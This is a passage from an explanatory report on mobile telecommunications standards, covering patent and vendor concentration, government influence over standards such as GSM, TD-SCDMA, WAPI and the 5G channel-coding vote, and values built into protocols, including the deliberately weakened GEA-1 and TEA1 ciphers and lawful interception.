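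Nokia had declared 248 patents, Ericsson 244, Qualcomm 228 and InterDigital 168, which together made up 72 per cent of the listed patents. Six other companies claimed essential patents without listing them, and one of these reportedly had a portfolio as large as those of the big four. If it had 220 patents, it would replace InterDigital in the top four, and the top-four share would fall to 65 per cent.

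InterDigital made its money mainly from licensing. A company that sells no phones has little use for other companies' patents, so a phone maker cannot offer it a cross-licence in place of royalties. Manufacturers that had exchanged GSM patents among themselves now had to pay cash as well. Bekkers and West estimated total UMTS royalties at 20 per cent.

*An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims* (Bekkers et al., 2011) compared patents that companies had claimed as essential to the 3G radio technology with a random sample of unclaimed patents from the same years and fields. A patent's technical value raised the chance of a claim, but its owner's involvement in standardisation raised it more. This supports the idea that companies heavily involved in standardisation shape the text of standards to their own benefit, although a claim does not prove that the standard needs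 the patent.

Many patents that owners declare essential to a standard are not essential to it. *Licensing Standards Essential Patents* (2024) reports 61,831 declarations for LTE, the main 4G standard, compared with 43,658 for UMTS, and cites a 2014 analysis in which very few of the LTE patents were essential to the radio sections. Patent owners make these declarations themselves, and ETSI does not check them.

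LexisNexis reports that patent offices had granted more than 66,000 families of declared 5G patents by October 2025, up from 53,000 in 2024 (a family covers one invention across countries). Its overall ranking, which also considers patent value and technical contributions, puts Huawei first, followed by Qualcomm, Samsung, Ericsson and LG. A Chinese research institute's count for March 2024, summarised in JETRO's *5G 標準必須特許及び標準提案に関する研究報告（2024 年）の概要紹介* (2024), also puts Huawei first and Qualcomm second, but has ZTE fifth and Ericsson sixth. Positions below the top two often change with the method, and ip fray's *Latest Patently rankings* reports another list on which LG has overtaken Samsung.

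Percentages are harder to find than rankings. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei–Qualcomm Patent Deal* reproduces figures from about 2021 in which Huawei held 15.4 per cent of granted 5G patent families, Samsung 13.3, Nokia 13.2 and Qualcomm 12.9. The top four therefore held about 55 per cent, and the top ten held more than 80 per cent. Ownership at the very top seems to have become somewhat less concentrated since UMTS, though the comparison is rough because researchers counted the UMTS patents differently.

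### Who sells the networks

Sales of network equipment have become more concentrated. Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung had 96 per cent of the world market for radio access networks, the masts and radios that phones connect to, in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Dell'Oro (Fierce Network, *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group*, 2026). Huawei and Ericsson alone had nearly two-thirds in 2025 (Fierce Network, *Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share*, 2025). The market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, reached a ten-year high that year (TelecomLead, *Global RAN Market Stabilizes in 2025*).

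Core networks route calls and data. The research firm Omdia found that five vendors had 86.1 per cent of 4G and 5G core network sales in 2025, down from 87.4 per cent. Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE together had 70.9 per cent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia's 2025 Mobile Core Network Leaders*. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia Widen Mobile Core Lead as 5G Spending Slows* reported Dell'Oro figures showing that those three companies had since raised their combined share by six percentage points.

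The figures vary widely by region, which the world totals don't show. The table lists the three largest radio network vendors in each region in 2025, using Omdia figures from TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026).

| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
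| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

### What the same arrangement achieved

The planners of GSM expected about 100 million users. By June 2015 there were around 7.5 billion mobile subscriptions worldwide, according to *Don't Fix What Isn't Broken* (Mallinson, 2016). Mallinson, who runs WiseHarbor, argues that existing licensing practices allowed exceptionally fast innovation and adoption. Despite the faults in its encryption, GSM let people take a phone from one country to another and let operators buy equipment from competing suppliers. Royalties also gave companies a reason to contribute good inventions to a shared standard instead of keeping them for a private one, and funded research by companies that sold no phones.

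The growth took place under this licensing system, but that doesn't prove the system caused it. Cheaper chips and rising incomes would have helped under any rules. Still, critics who say the system kept newcomers out need to explain how so many of them, and Huawei in particular, entered the market.

Huawei began as a buyer of patent licences. In November 2001 Qualcomm (2001) announced that Huawei had taken a royalty-bearing licence to make 2G and 3G network equipment. Huawei received its first licensing income ten years later, from Motorola. Its white paper *Respecting and Protecting Intellectual Property* reports that the company had paid more than $6 billion in royalties since 2001 and had received more than $1.4 billion. By then it had more than 100 patent licences, including cross-licences, with companies such as Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens.

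In 2020 Huawei agreed to pay Qualcomm $1.8 billion in back royalties, and Qualcomm received a licence to some of Huawei's patents, according to the Belt and Road Portal's *Huawei, Qualcomm see room for synergy* (2020). In October 2026 the two companies announced a broader cross-licence, their first to cover 5G. Under the deal, Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's American patents if regulators approve.

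Huawei's history is strong evidence that a company can start with no patents to trade and become one of the largest owners. But it took Huawei about two decades, several billion dollars and a huge home market, and few start-ups have any of these. The older licensors still earn more. Huawei's patent income in 2024 was $630 million, compared with $1.27 billion for Ericsson, $2 billion for Nokia and $5.57 billion for Qualcomm, according to ip fray's *Huawei earned over $630 million in patent licensing revenue in 2024*.

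### Standards, scale and regulation

An ITU paper lists market liberalisation and a lower risk of single-supplier markets among the benefits of standards, and entry barriers and a bias towards large vendors among the drawbacks. All four occurred in the mobile phone market, so it is hard to tell how much of the concentration came from the standard.

Handsets and network equipment follow the same standards, and many of the same patents cover both. The five companies that had dominated GSM, all large patent owners, sold their handset businesses. RCR Wireless' *Fair returns on R&D from SEP licensing* dates the sales to 2005 for Alcatel and Siemens, 2011 for Ericsson, 2012 for Motorola and 2014 for Nokia. Many new handset brands replaced them, while the market for radio networks narrowed to five suppliers. If essential patents were the main cause of concentration, both markets should have stayed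 closed.

Economies of scale explain the difference better. A network supplier has to pay for research on several generations of equipment at once, and it sells to a few operators that are reluctant to replace equipment they have already installed. Huawei spent 192.3 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) on research and development in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of its revenue. A phone brand, by contrast, can buy its most difficult component, the modem chip, from a company such as Qualcomm.

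Regulation accounts for another part. GSM patents were so powerful partly because governments had left European operators no alternative. Governments owned most of the operators, and a 1987 European directive reserved frequencies for GSM. The regional table also reflects government decisions. Huawei sells equipment for the same 5G standard everywhere, but the United States has largely kept the company out of American networks.

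The standard's remaining effect is to give patent owners bargaining power over companies with no patents to trade, though even that depends on the licence terms. Qualcomm's licences in China used to give its smaller customers free access to the patents of its larger ones. A Chinese antitrust settlement ended this in 2015, and Fortune's *Qualcomm deal sparks China smartphone patent skirmishes* (2015) reported that Huawei and ZTE could now seek royalties from younger Chinese phone makers. Contracts with Qualcomm, the most powerful patent owner, had let those companies sell phones without patents of their own, and they lost that protection when a regulator acted against Qualcomm.

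## State direction of telecommunications standards

State direction means a government steering what its companies or delegates propose and support. Governments were steering mobile standards well before Chinese regulators intervened in Qualcomm's licences. Ministries in Europe, China and the United States have all tried to influence standards bodies' decisions. Two companies from the same country may back the same design only because both would profit from it, so shared nationality is poor evidence of state direction.

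The most direct evidence of state direction would be a ministry's instruction to support a particular proposal, but governments rarely publish these. Subsidies for submitting proposals are easier to document. They show that a government wants more participation, though a company that receives them may still choose what to propose. Legal mandates, such as a rule that all phones must use a certain standard, are public but apply only within the country. Companies from one country might also vote together against their own commercial interests, which an outsider can recognise only by knowing what those interests were. Pressure from security agencies to weaken encryption would also count, but it tends to leave fewer public records.

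### European governments and GSM

In 1982 the Dutch and Nordic telecommunications authorities proposed a single European mobile system to CEPT, the conference of Europe's postal and telecommunications administrations. Dupuis, who led the French delegation, writes in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most state-owned operators of the time were monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected their national equipment makers.

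In February 1987 the delegations met in Madeira to choose a radio technology. Thirteen of the fifteen wanted a narrowband design, to which most participants had contributed. France and West Germany held out for a partly proprietary wideband design from Alcatel. Haug (2007), who chaired the group, recalls in *The Road To GSM* that the French and Germans preferred narrowband at the working level but wideband at the high level, so the decision rested with politicians. The British representative, Stephen Temple, suggested adopting narrowband as a "working assumption". According to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*, this let the French and German delegates save face.

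Ministers from France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom settled the matter in Bonn on 19 May 1987 by accepting narrowband and calling for a memorandum committing operators to GSM. At France's request, they also insisted on slow frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps changing frequency so that no call suffers the worst interference for long. Most delegations had feared its complexity. Dupuis believes that without frequency hopping, a rival technology would soon have overtaken GSM.

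Governments then helped create a market. *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987) required member states to reserve the 905–914 and 950–959 MHz bands, or equivalent frequencies. Fourteen operators promised to buy GSM networks and open them by 1991. Temple's *GSM MOU* (2007) adds that governments awarded the frequencies by comparing applicants' plans and adopted a policy of two competing operators that was explicitly tied to GSM. The German operator Mannesmann did most to get handsets made, because it had no alternative technology.

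State direction by instruction and by law worked here, but the French and German governments used their power to give up a design from a favoured manufacturer, the opposite of what people usually fear. Engineers did nearly all the technical work, including three years of writing 6,000 pages of specifications. Dupuis advised later standard-makers not to expect too much from politicians. The European Commission's own experts had doubted that the group would ever agree, or that a digital system was feasible.

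### TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard

China's government decided that its huge home market justified a Chinese alternative to foreign 3G technology, according to *3G in China*. The China Academy of Telecommunications Technology (CATT) and the equipment maker Datang developed TD-SCDMA, and the ITU accepted it as one of several 3G standards. Because the ITU accepted rival standards too, its approval gave TD-SCDMA official status but did not bring it customers.

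In January 2009, after postponing 3G licences several times, the government secured an operator for TD-SCDMA by licensing China Mobile, the largest, to use it. Its smaller competitors, China Unicom and China Telecom, got licences for WCDMA and CDMA2000, which operators abroad already used. Knowledge at Wharton reported before the award that China Mobile was believed to be unhappy about getting the least mature technology. ChinaBizGov (2009) described how the industry ministry tried to compensate with extra spectrum, financial aid and a place on the official procurement list.

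By July 2011 about 6 per cent of China Mobile's subscribers used 3G, compared with 14 per cent at China Unicom and 21 per cent at China Telecom. China Mobile had far more subscribers to convert, so TD-SCDMA, the 3G standard it used, may not account for the whole gap. Few operators abroad ever used TD-SCDMA. China Mobile had invested an estimated 200 billion yuan (about $32 billion) in it by the end of 2014, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014).

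This is good evidence of a government overriding a company's commercial interests, since China Mobile would probably have chosen WCDMA if given the choice. It is much weaker evidence that China could direct a standard abroad. Marukawa (2014) found little negative impact on foreign industries. TD-LTE, the 4G technology that followed, did better in other countries, partly because 3GPP developed it as one mode of the common LTE standard.

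### WAPI and the ISO ballot

WAPI was a Chinese method of securing Wi-Fi connections, and its main rival was 802.11i, from the US-based engineering association IEEE. The Chinese government planned to make WAPI mandatory for all companies in China but shelved the plan after the US government complained, according to the Mail & Guardian. China then asked ISO to approve WAPI as an international standard.

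Only eight of 25 ISO members supported WAPI, short of the 17 needed for a two-thirds majority, China Economic Review reported. ISO members chose 802.11i instead in March 2006. During the five-month ballot, the IEEE's Wi-Fi group published detailed arguments against WAPI, and some ISO members commented on the intense lobbying, according to InformationWeek. The Chinese industry group behind WAPI accused its opponents of spreading false information. The Chinese government sent a circular to ISO's headquarters and some national bodies, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006).

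American pressure helped to stop the WAPI mandate, and China lost the ballot despite applying pressure of its own. A government that can order its own companies to use a standard still has to persuade other countries' national bodies to vote for it. Those bodies had little reason to prefer WAPI to a security method that Wi-Fi makers outside China already supported.

### The 5G coding decision and the attack on Lenovo

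Radio signals pick up errors, so phones and masts add extra bits that let the receiver correct them. A channel code is the set of rules for adding these bits. In 2016 a 3GPP working group had to choose codes for 5G's data channel, which carries things like video, and its control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone may transmit. Qualcomm led support for LDPC codes, Huawei for polar codes, and LG and others for the turbo codes that 4G used.

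The table shows which codes several Chinese companies supported for the data channel at the first two of three meetings. Some companies signed more than one proposal.

| Company | Gothenburg, August 2016 | Lisbon, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Polar | Polar; LDPC with polar |
| China Unicom, Spreadtrum | Polar | Polar; LDPC with polar |
| ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Potevio, Xinwei | LDPC | Polar; LDPC with polar |
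| CATT | Turbo | Polar |
| Lenovo | LDPC | LDPC |

In August the Chinese companies did not vote as a bloc. CATT, the state-owned developer of TD-SCDMA, sided with Ericsson and LG, and state-owned Potevio sided with Qualcomm.

By October all of them except Lenovo had signed a proposal from Huawei, which looks more like coordination. But InterDigital, an American company, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one, also switched from LDPC between the two meetings, and Beijing could hardly have instructed InterDigital. Deutsche Telekom also signed the Huawei proposals. Huawei may have lobbied well or offered support on other issues in return. The mixed proposal also let companies keep LDPC for large blocks of data, so ZTE could sign it without contradicting its own analysis, which still found LDPC cheaper to implement than polar codes.

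According to TechNode (2018), only Huawei voted in Lisbon for polar codes alone, its first choice, while most Chinese manufacturers favoured the combination. In 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), Ericsson, LG, Sony and others warned of significant risk in polar codes, which had no commercial implementations at the time.

At about three in the morning, the group accepted LDPC for large blocks of data and put off the decision on small ones. At a meeting in Reno, Nevada, in November, it chose LDPC for the data channel and polar codes for the control channel, and every 5G phone now uses both. Lenovo voted for polar codes this time.

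Few people outside the industry noticed until May 2018, when posts about Lenovo's first vote spread on the Chinese website Zhihu and critics accused the company of betraying China. The United States had just banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, which made dependence on foreign technology a sensitive subject. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, responded with an open letter. According to Caixin's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), Liu said that Lenovo had backed Huawei on the principles of protecting the company's interests and safeguarding national and industrial development. Liu also wrote that Lenovo had previously built up very little technical support for polar codes.

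That comes close to admitting that Lenovo voted for the country against a commercial interest. But Liu was defending the company against a charge of treason, and had a strong reason to make an ordinary compromise sound patriotic. Lenovo's vice-president Huang Ying gave a more commercial account, which China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises. Huang said the debates were mainly about technical questions and company interests, and that many other Chinese companies had supported LDPC. Huawei and Lenovo had talked through their differences after Lisbon. An industry official who attended the meetings backed up Huang's account.

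State media did not all join the attack. China Daily's *Normal for firms to vote for technical standards* (2018) carried a commentary defending Lenovo's right to vote in its own interests. Even so, the episode probably made it riskier for a Chinese company to vote against Huawei. Such public anger can pressure companies to conform without government instruction, and a count of later votes could not distinguish one influence from the other.

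### New IP at the ITU

In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a redesign of the Internet Protocol, which governs how networks address and forward data. Huawei argued that the existing protocol could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery or adequately connect very different kinds of network.

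The IETF, which maintains the Internet Protocol, replied in 2020 that it saw no need for a wholesale replacement and that engineers could extend the existing protocols. Western governments also objected, and the ITU has not adopted New IP. Opponents worried about the choice of venue as well as the technology because, as *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) explains, they saw a challenge to the IETF's role and to a decentralised, non-governmental way of running the internet.

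New IP has the most open government involvement of the Chinese proposals to standards bodies described here, because a ministry put its name to it. It is less clear whether the ministry was directing Huawei. Huawei sells the routers that a new protocol would require, so it had a commercial interest in the proposal and may have recruited the ministry. The ITU was a sensible place to propose it, since governments are full members there. Carnegie Endowment (2021) reports that American companies commenting on Chinese participation in standards thought "nation state politics" was more likely to drive decisions at the ITU than elsewhere.

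The same feature makes it difficult to get a proposal approved at the ITU. Texts with regulatory implications need the support of 70 per cent of the states that reply to a consultation, so just over 30 per cent of those states could have blocked New IP if it had reached that stage.

### American export controls

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying listed organisations with American technology without a licence. The rules treat some conversations as exports, so an American company may be transferring technology illegally if one of its engineers explains an unpublished design to a Huawei engineer.

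Published information is exempt, and 3GPP posts its documents publicly, so presenting a paper was probably safe. But much of the bargaining happens in corridors and small drafting groups, where engineers explain things that are not in the paper. Companies could not be sure which of these conversations the rules allowed. Some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away, which left Huawei's engineers with less opposition in the meetings. It is unclear how many engineers stayed away.

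The department tried to fix this in June 2020 with a rule that let American companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei, without a licence, for work in standards bodies. The rule did not cover all the other Chinese organisations on the Entity List, so engineers still had to check who else was taking part. A second rule, in September 2022, extended the permission to every organisation on the list and to certain software. An official of the mobile industry association GSMA said in 2021 that a geographic split in 5G standards was unlikely, according to the South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*.

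For about a year, American law discouraged companies from attending meetings that they had a commercial reason to attend. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence for most claims about Chinese companies. The government presumably weakened its own companies' position by accident while trying to restrict Huawei. ITIF (2021), an American technology policy think tank, urged the government to ensure that no barriers kept US companies out of international standards bodies.

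### Do Chinese companies vote as a bloc?

China's leaders regard standards as strategic. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ruhlig (2023) quotes a 2016 statement by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council that described a "rare historic opportunity to catch up and leapfrog ahead" in technology. Kerry (2024), in *Small yards, big tents*, describes the Chinese system as state-driven, with ministries leading in the sectors they oversee and companies doing most of the drafting. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, argue that China seeks dominance over emerging technologies by taking leadership positions in the organisations that shape them.

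Local, provincial and national governments support this policy by subsidizing proposals. More than half of the industry commenters in the Carnegie Endowment's account believed that China's political system encourages more participation than the market would. These commenters compete with Chinese companies, so they have a motive to complain, but they also attend the same meetings as those companies.

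None of this shows that the government tells companies how to vote. If it did, state-owned companies at least would probably have agreed on a 5G code before the Gothenburg meeting. Huawei and ZTE are commercial rivals, as their patent dispute in Germany showed. According to 3GPP's list of documents, they also signed separate proposals with the same title at the Lisbon meeting, on scheduling very short transmissions. Ericsson signed both proposals, so they may have been compatible. At the same meeting, Huawei and Qualcomm, the main opponents over channel coding, jointly sponsored several proposals on other subjects.

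Chinese participants would have had limited power in 3GPP even if they had all voted together. CircleID (2018) reproduced figures from the Chinese trade press showing that they made 30 per cent of contributions and held just over 23 per cent of votes. Because a proposal needed 71 per cent of votes to pass, they would have needed another six or seven percentage points even to block one.

China's purchasing power may matter more than its votes. Its three big operators, all state-owned, had more than a billion 4G subscribers between them in 2018, and CircleID argued that suppliers such as Nokia and Ericsson did not dare oppose their largest customers. The government could therefore influence the position of a European company that hopes to win a contract, and researchers looking for coordinated Chinese votes would miss that influence.

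*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* reports that Chinese participants had a smaller share of chairs than of attendees in the IEEE's Wi-Fi group, as they did at 3GPP and the IETF. Huawei, however, had become the largest single source of attendees in all three bodies and, like other large companies, had more than its share of chairs. It had also hired far more people with previous standards experience than any other company, which should help it win more chairs. Much of what looks like a national trend is therefore one company's strategy, though government support may have helped pay for it.

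The United States Studies Centre cites researchers at several institutions who argue that talk of sudden Chinese domination ignores the experience of participants in standards bodies. The evidence suggests that the Chinese government gets its companies to participate but has much less control over what they support there. The ITU may be an exception, because the government has its own seat.

### Western strategies and the contest over 6G

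Western governments have moved closer to the state direction they criticise. Australia's industry department openly wants international standards to reflect Australian values, according to the United States Studies Centre. The White House's 2024 plan for implementing its standards strategy included incentives to take part in standards work. According to Kerry, the European Commission has sought power to write its own "common specifications" when it finds the work of standards bodies inadequate. Some of these governments now also have programmes for AI agent standards.

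Strategies do not always lead to much activity. The United States Studies Centre notes that some observers dismissed one celebrated transatlantic arrangement on standards as an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful". ITIF warns that governments that do more, by picking priorities, may lock in inferior standards. A company may also find it harder to object to a compatriot's weak proposal once its government has declared the subject a national priority. Lenovo found it hard to oppose a compatriot's proposal even without a formal declaration.

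The next test is 6G, for which the United States and nine other governments endorsed common principles, including security and openness, in February 2024. China was not among them. The technical work has nevertheless stayed in 3GPP, with Chinese and Western companies in the same groups. In October 2025 ZTE and Apple jointly moderated the discussion of 6G channel coding, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025). A moderator has some of the influence of a chair, because it collects the companies' views and drafts proposals for the group to consider.

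ZTE moderated again in Gothenburg in February 2026. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) records that the study uses LDPC and polar codes as its baseline and considers extensions to them. The 2016 compromise is therefore the starting point for the next generation of networks. A company with a completely different code would first have to persuade the group to consider codes outside that baseline, whichever government supported it.

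## Values built into telecommunications protocols

A protocol embeds a value when it makes some conduct easy, difficult or impossible for everyone who uses it, and that conduct affects something people care about, such as privacy. Strong encryption makes eavesdropping difficult, while a standard way for operators to copy calls to the police makes interception easy. If a protocol lets only the network choose the cipher, a user cannot insist on a strong one. The choice between LDPC and polar codes mattered to companies, but it did not affect what people could do to one another, because either code would have corrected errors for every caller alike. Designers of agent protocols embed a value when they decide whether to give people a way to stop an agent.

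Some of these effects are intended and others are accidental. Both may harm users equally, but only an intended weakness reflects the interests of the people who drafted or approved the text. More careful review might be enough to prevent an accidental one. ETSI seems to have produced one weak cipher on purpose and another by mistake, both for the same mobile data service.

### A 64-bit key with 40 bits of strength

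GSM's data service, GPRS, gave many people their first mobile internet connection. In 1998, ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed the cipher GEA-1 to protect GPRS data from eavesdroppers. It takes a 64-bit key, so an attacker trying every key would have 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, to try. Each bit of strength a cipher loses halves the work of breaking it.

Beierle, Derbez and colleagues obtained the secret design of GEA-1 from an anonymous source and found that its real strength was about 40 bits, as they reported in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021). GEA-1 uses the key to set the starting positions of three registers (small stores of bits). Two of the registers hold 64 bits between them and should have had close to 2⁶⁴ possible combined starting positions. The way the designers set them up left only 2⁴⁰, about a trillion,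 which cut an eavesdropper's work by a factor of nearly 17 million.

To test whether this could have happened by chance, the researchers generated a million random pairs of registers of the same lengths. Nearly all of them lost fewer than five bits, and the worst five lost nine, while GEA-1 lost 24. Each further bit of loss in the random pairs was roughly four times rarer than the one before. If that pattern continued to 24 bits, the odds would be about one in 200 trillion. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it agrees with the team's own comparison to getting all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists*, 2021).

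Export rules also gave the designers a motive to weaken the cipher. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998), it had to be "generally exportable", and SAGE was to make it as strong as that requirement allowed. Beierle and colleagues also point to a French decree of 1998 that relaxed controls on ciphers with no more than 2⁴⁰ possible keys. The matching limit is suggestive, but the exemption covered use and import, not export, and the same decree exempted ordinary mobile phones separately. The stronger evidence is in Vice's *Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*, where an ETSI spokesperson confirmed that export controls had limited GEA-1's strength. The weakness was almost certainly deliberate, although it is still unclear which country's rules set the limit at 40 bits.

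GEA-1's successor, GEA-2, followed about a year later, once governments had eased export controls. It also had a 64-bit key, and Beierle and colleagues broke it in about 2⁴⁵ steps, though they needed far more known data than for GEA-1. They found no sign that anyone had weakened GEA-2 intentionally. Both designs were secret, so a phone's owner could not have known about either weakness.

### How long GEA-1 lasted

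In 2011, the researchers Nohl and Melette publicly demonstrated an attack on the GEA-1 cipher. ETSI banned the cipher from phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues later tested six phones released between 2016 and 2018, including the iPhone 8 and the Samsung Galaxy S9, with modems from five manufacturers. All six still supported GEA-1. Phone makers could ignore the ban without failing certification until January 2021, when the industry's certification scheme added a test for it after Beierle and colleagues reported the problem.

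In the early 2000s few websites used encryption of their own, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could have read almost everything a person did online. By 2021 most traffic used 4G and had a second layer of encryption, and the researchers no longer saw a serious threat to users. Beierle and colleagues cite a survey of 100 operators in which none preferred GEA-1, four preferred GEA-2, 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3 and 38 preferred no encryption. The standard permits this last choice because it requires phones to support unencrypted connections and lets operators decide whether to use them. By then, this openly published option was exposing customers of far more operators than the secret weakness in GEA-1 was.

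Old ciphers also survive because phones fall back on 2G where newer networks have poor coverage. *A5/1 is in the Air* (2025) warns that attackers can push a phone from 4G or 5G down to 2G, where GSM's original ciphers are still in use. A better cipher in a new standard therefore only partly protects a phone that still accepts the old one. This is good evidence of lock-in, and in this case the locked-in choice did carry a value.

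### TEA1 and the export version of police radio

TETRA is a European radio standard for police forces, emergency services, railways, pipelines and power companies, with dedicated networks in more than 120 countries. ETSI kept its ciphers secret for over two decades. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) recovered three of them from Motorola radio software and found that one, TEA1, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which an ordinary graphics card could search in under a minute.

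The cipher has an explicit step that compresses the key, so this time no statistics were needed to show that the weakening was deliberate. According to the Crypto Museum, one of the developers said that the reduction was mandatory for export approval and clearly visible in the code. ETSI (2023) acknowledged that it had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption, but it rejected the word "backdoor".

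Who knew about TEA1's reduced key matters more than whether it is called a backdoor. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's TETRA committee, gave Zetter an unusually frank account in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. SAGE had developed the ciphers, and some of its members at the time belonged to governments. The TETRA group learned that TEA1 had a reduced key only when SAGE delivered it. Manufacturers knew after that, under confidentiality agreements, but their customers could not have learned it from any public source.

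TETRA also gave different customers different protection. ETSI reserved TEA2 for emergency services and similar users in Europe. Emergency services elsewhere could have TEA3 if export authorities agreed, but Murgatroyd said that some western European suppliers had failed to get permission and had to sell TEA1 instead. Most industrial users also had TEA1. In effect, a buyer's level of security depended on how far European governments trusted them. Buyers of TEA1, the weakest version, might never learn that stronger ones existed.

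Meijer and colleagues concluded that TEA1 could not be repaired in a way that remained compatible with existing radios. An organisation that wants a better cipher has to update or replace every radio on its network, and it has no secure way to run both ciphers during the change. ETSI released new ciphers in October 2022 and recommends that those who still use TEA1 add end-to-end encryption, an extra layer of encryption between the two people communicating.

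Another serious flaw in TETRA was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published, where anyone could have found it, so secrecy does not explain everything that went wrong. There is no suggestion that anyone put the flaw there deliberately. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers had discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all.

### Interception in mobile standards

Lawful interception means that an operator gives the authorities copies of a person's communications, or records of them, under national law. A 3GPP subgroup, SA3-LI, writes the technical specifications for it. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) reports that these specifications cover every generation from 2G to 5G and help operators comply with the law efficiently and securely. 3GPP has begun work on the next generation with its *Study on Lawful Interception for 6G* (2026).

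Under 3GPP's *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions*, national regulations determine which functions an operator has to provide. The specifications do not define who may be intercepted. A common design saves manufacturers from building a separate system for each country, but it also lets a government with few legal safeguards require functions that engineers have already designed and tested for countries with many safeguards.

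In *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition*, Becker, ten Oever and Nanni (2024) found that the rivalry between American and Chinese participants over 5G did not extend to 3GPP's work on interception. European and US governments, which complain most about Chinese state direction, take part directly in this work, while the Chinese government does not. Becker and colleagues suggest that bringing China further into standardisation could help to build trust. PITG's *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal* (2025), a summary of related research, warns that standards can make insecurity permanent when powerful participants benefit from it.

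### The IETF's refusal

The same question came up in an IETF working group in 1999, and the leadership decided that the whole organisation should answer it. Its call for views, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, asked whether some other body would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF might do it better by making interception as secure as possible and ensuring a reliable audit trail. The debate took four months and thousands of emails, according to a news report in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*.

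In RFC 2804, the IETF (2000) decided not to consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. One reason was that laws vary widely among the countries where people use those standards, so the IETF thought bodies working within a single jurisdiction were better suited to handle such requirements. It also believed that users were best served by knowing as much as possible about the security of their connections.

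The IETF went further in 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), published as RFC 7258, records the community's consensus that mass monitoring is a technical attack, which the designers of IETF protocols should mitigate where possible. It conflicts only in part with 3GPP's work, because it concerns the widespread and often covert collection of everyone's data, and a person can object to that while accepting the interception of one suspect's calls under a warrant.

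Law explains much of the difference between the two bodies. Mobile operators need licences, and governments can make interception a condition of doing business. In the United States, a 1994 law known as CALEA requires telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. An operator that blocked the 3GPP specifications would still have had to comply, probably at greater expense. The IETF writes protocols for networks in many countries and doesn't run any of them, so it could refuse without breaking the law.

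Membership and decision rules made it even easier for the IETF to refuse. 3GPP's members are mostly operators and their suppliers, who share an interest in meeting legal requirements cheaply and can settle disputes by voting. The IETF decides by rough consensus, so supporters of interception would have had to answer the objection that it made communications less secure, even if they were in the majority.

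Corporate concentration is a poor explanation for the values in these standards, because 3GPP and the IETF took different positions on interception even though the same five large companies, including Cisco and Huawei, were prominent in both.

The IETF's refusal to standardize interception also had less effect than its supporters might have hoped, because customers who needed it could still get it from the company that made their routers. In 2004 Cisco described its own interception architecture in RFC 3924, which included a note from the IETF's steering group explaining why such designs were specific to a vendor and not a matter for IETF standards. Fred Baker of Cisco is a named author of both RFC 3924 and RFC 2804.

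### Salt Typhoon

A system that lets an operator copy communications for the police is also attractive to spies. In 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. That November, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

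The hackers therefore obtained material connected with interception, the danger that opponents of built-in wiretapping had warned about. But the agencies did not say that the hackers had entered through the interception systems or that a 3GPP specification was at fault. American networks had broader problems. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had received a warning four years earlier that weaknesses in those networks had created a "perilous" situation. The warning came in a cyber agency's report that the government withheld, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*.

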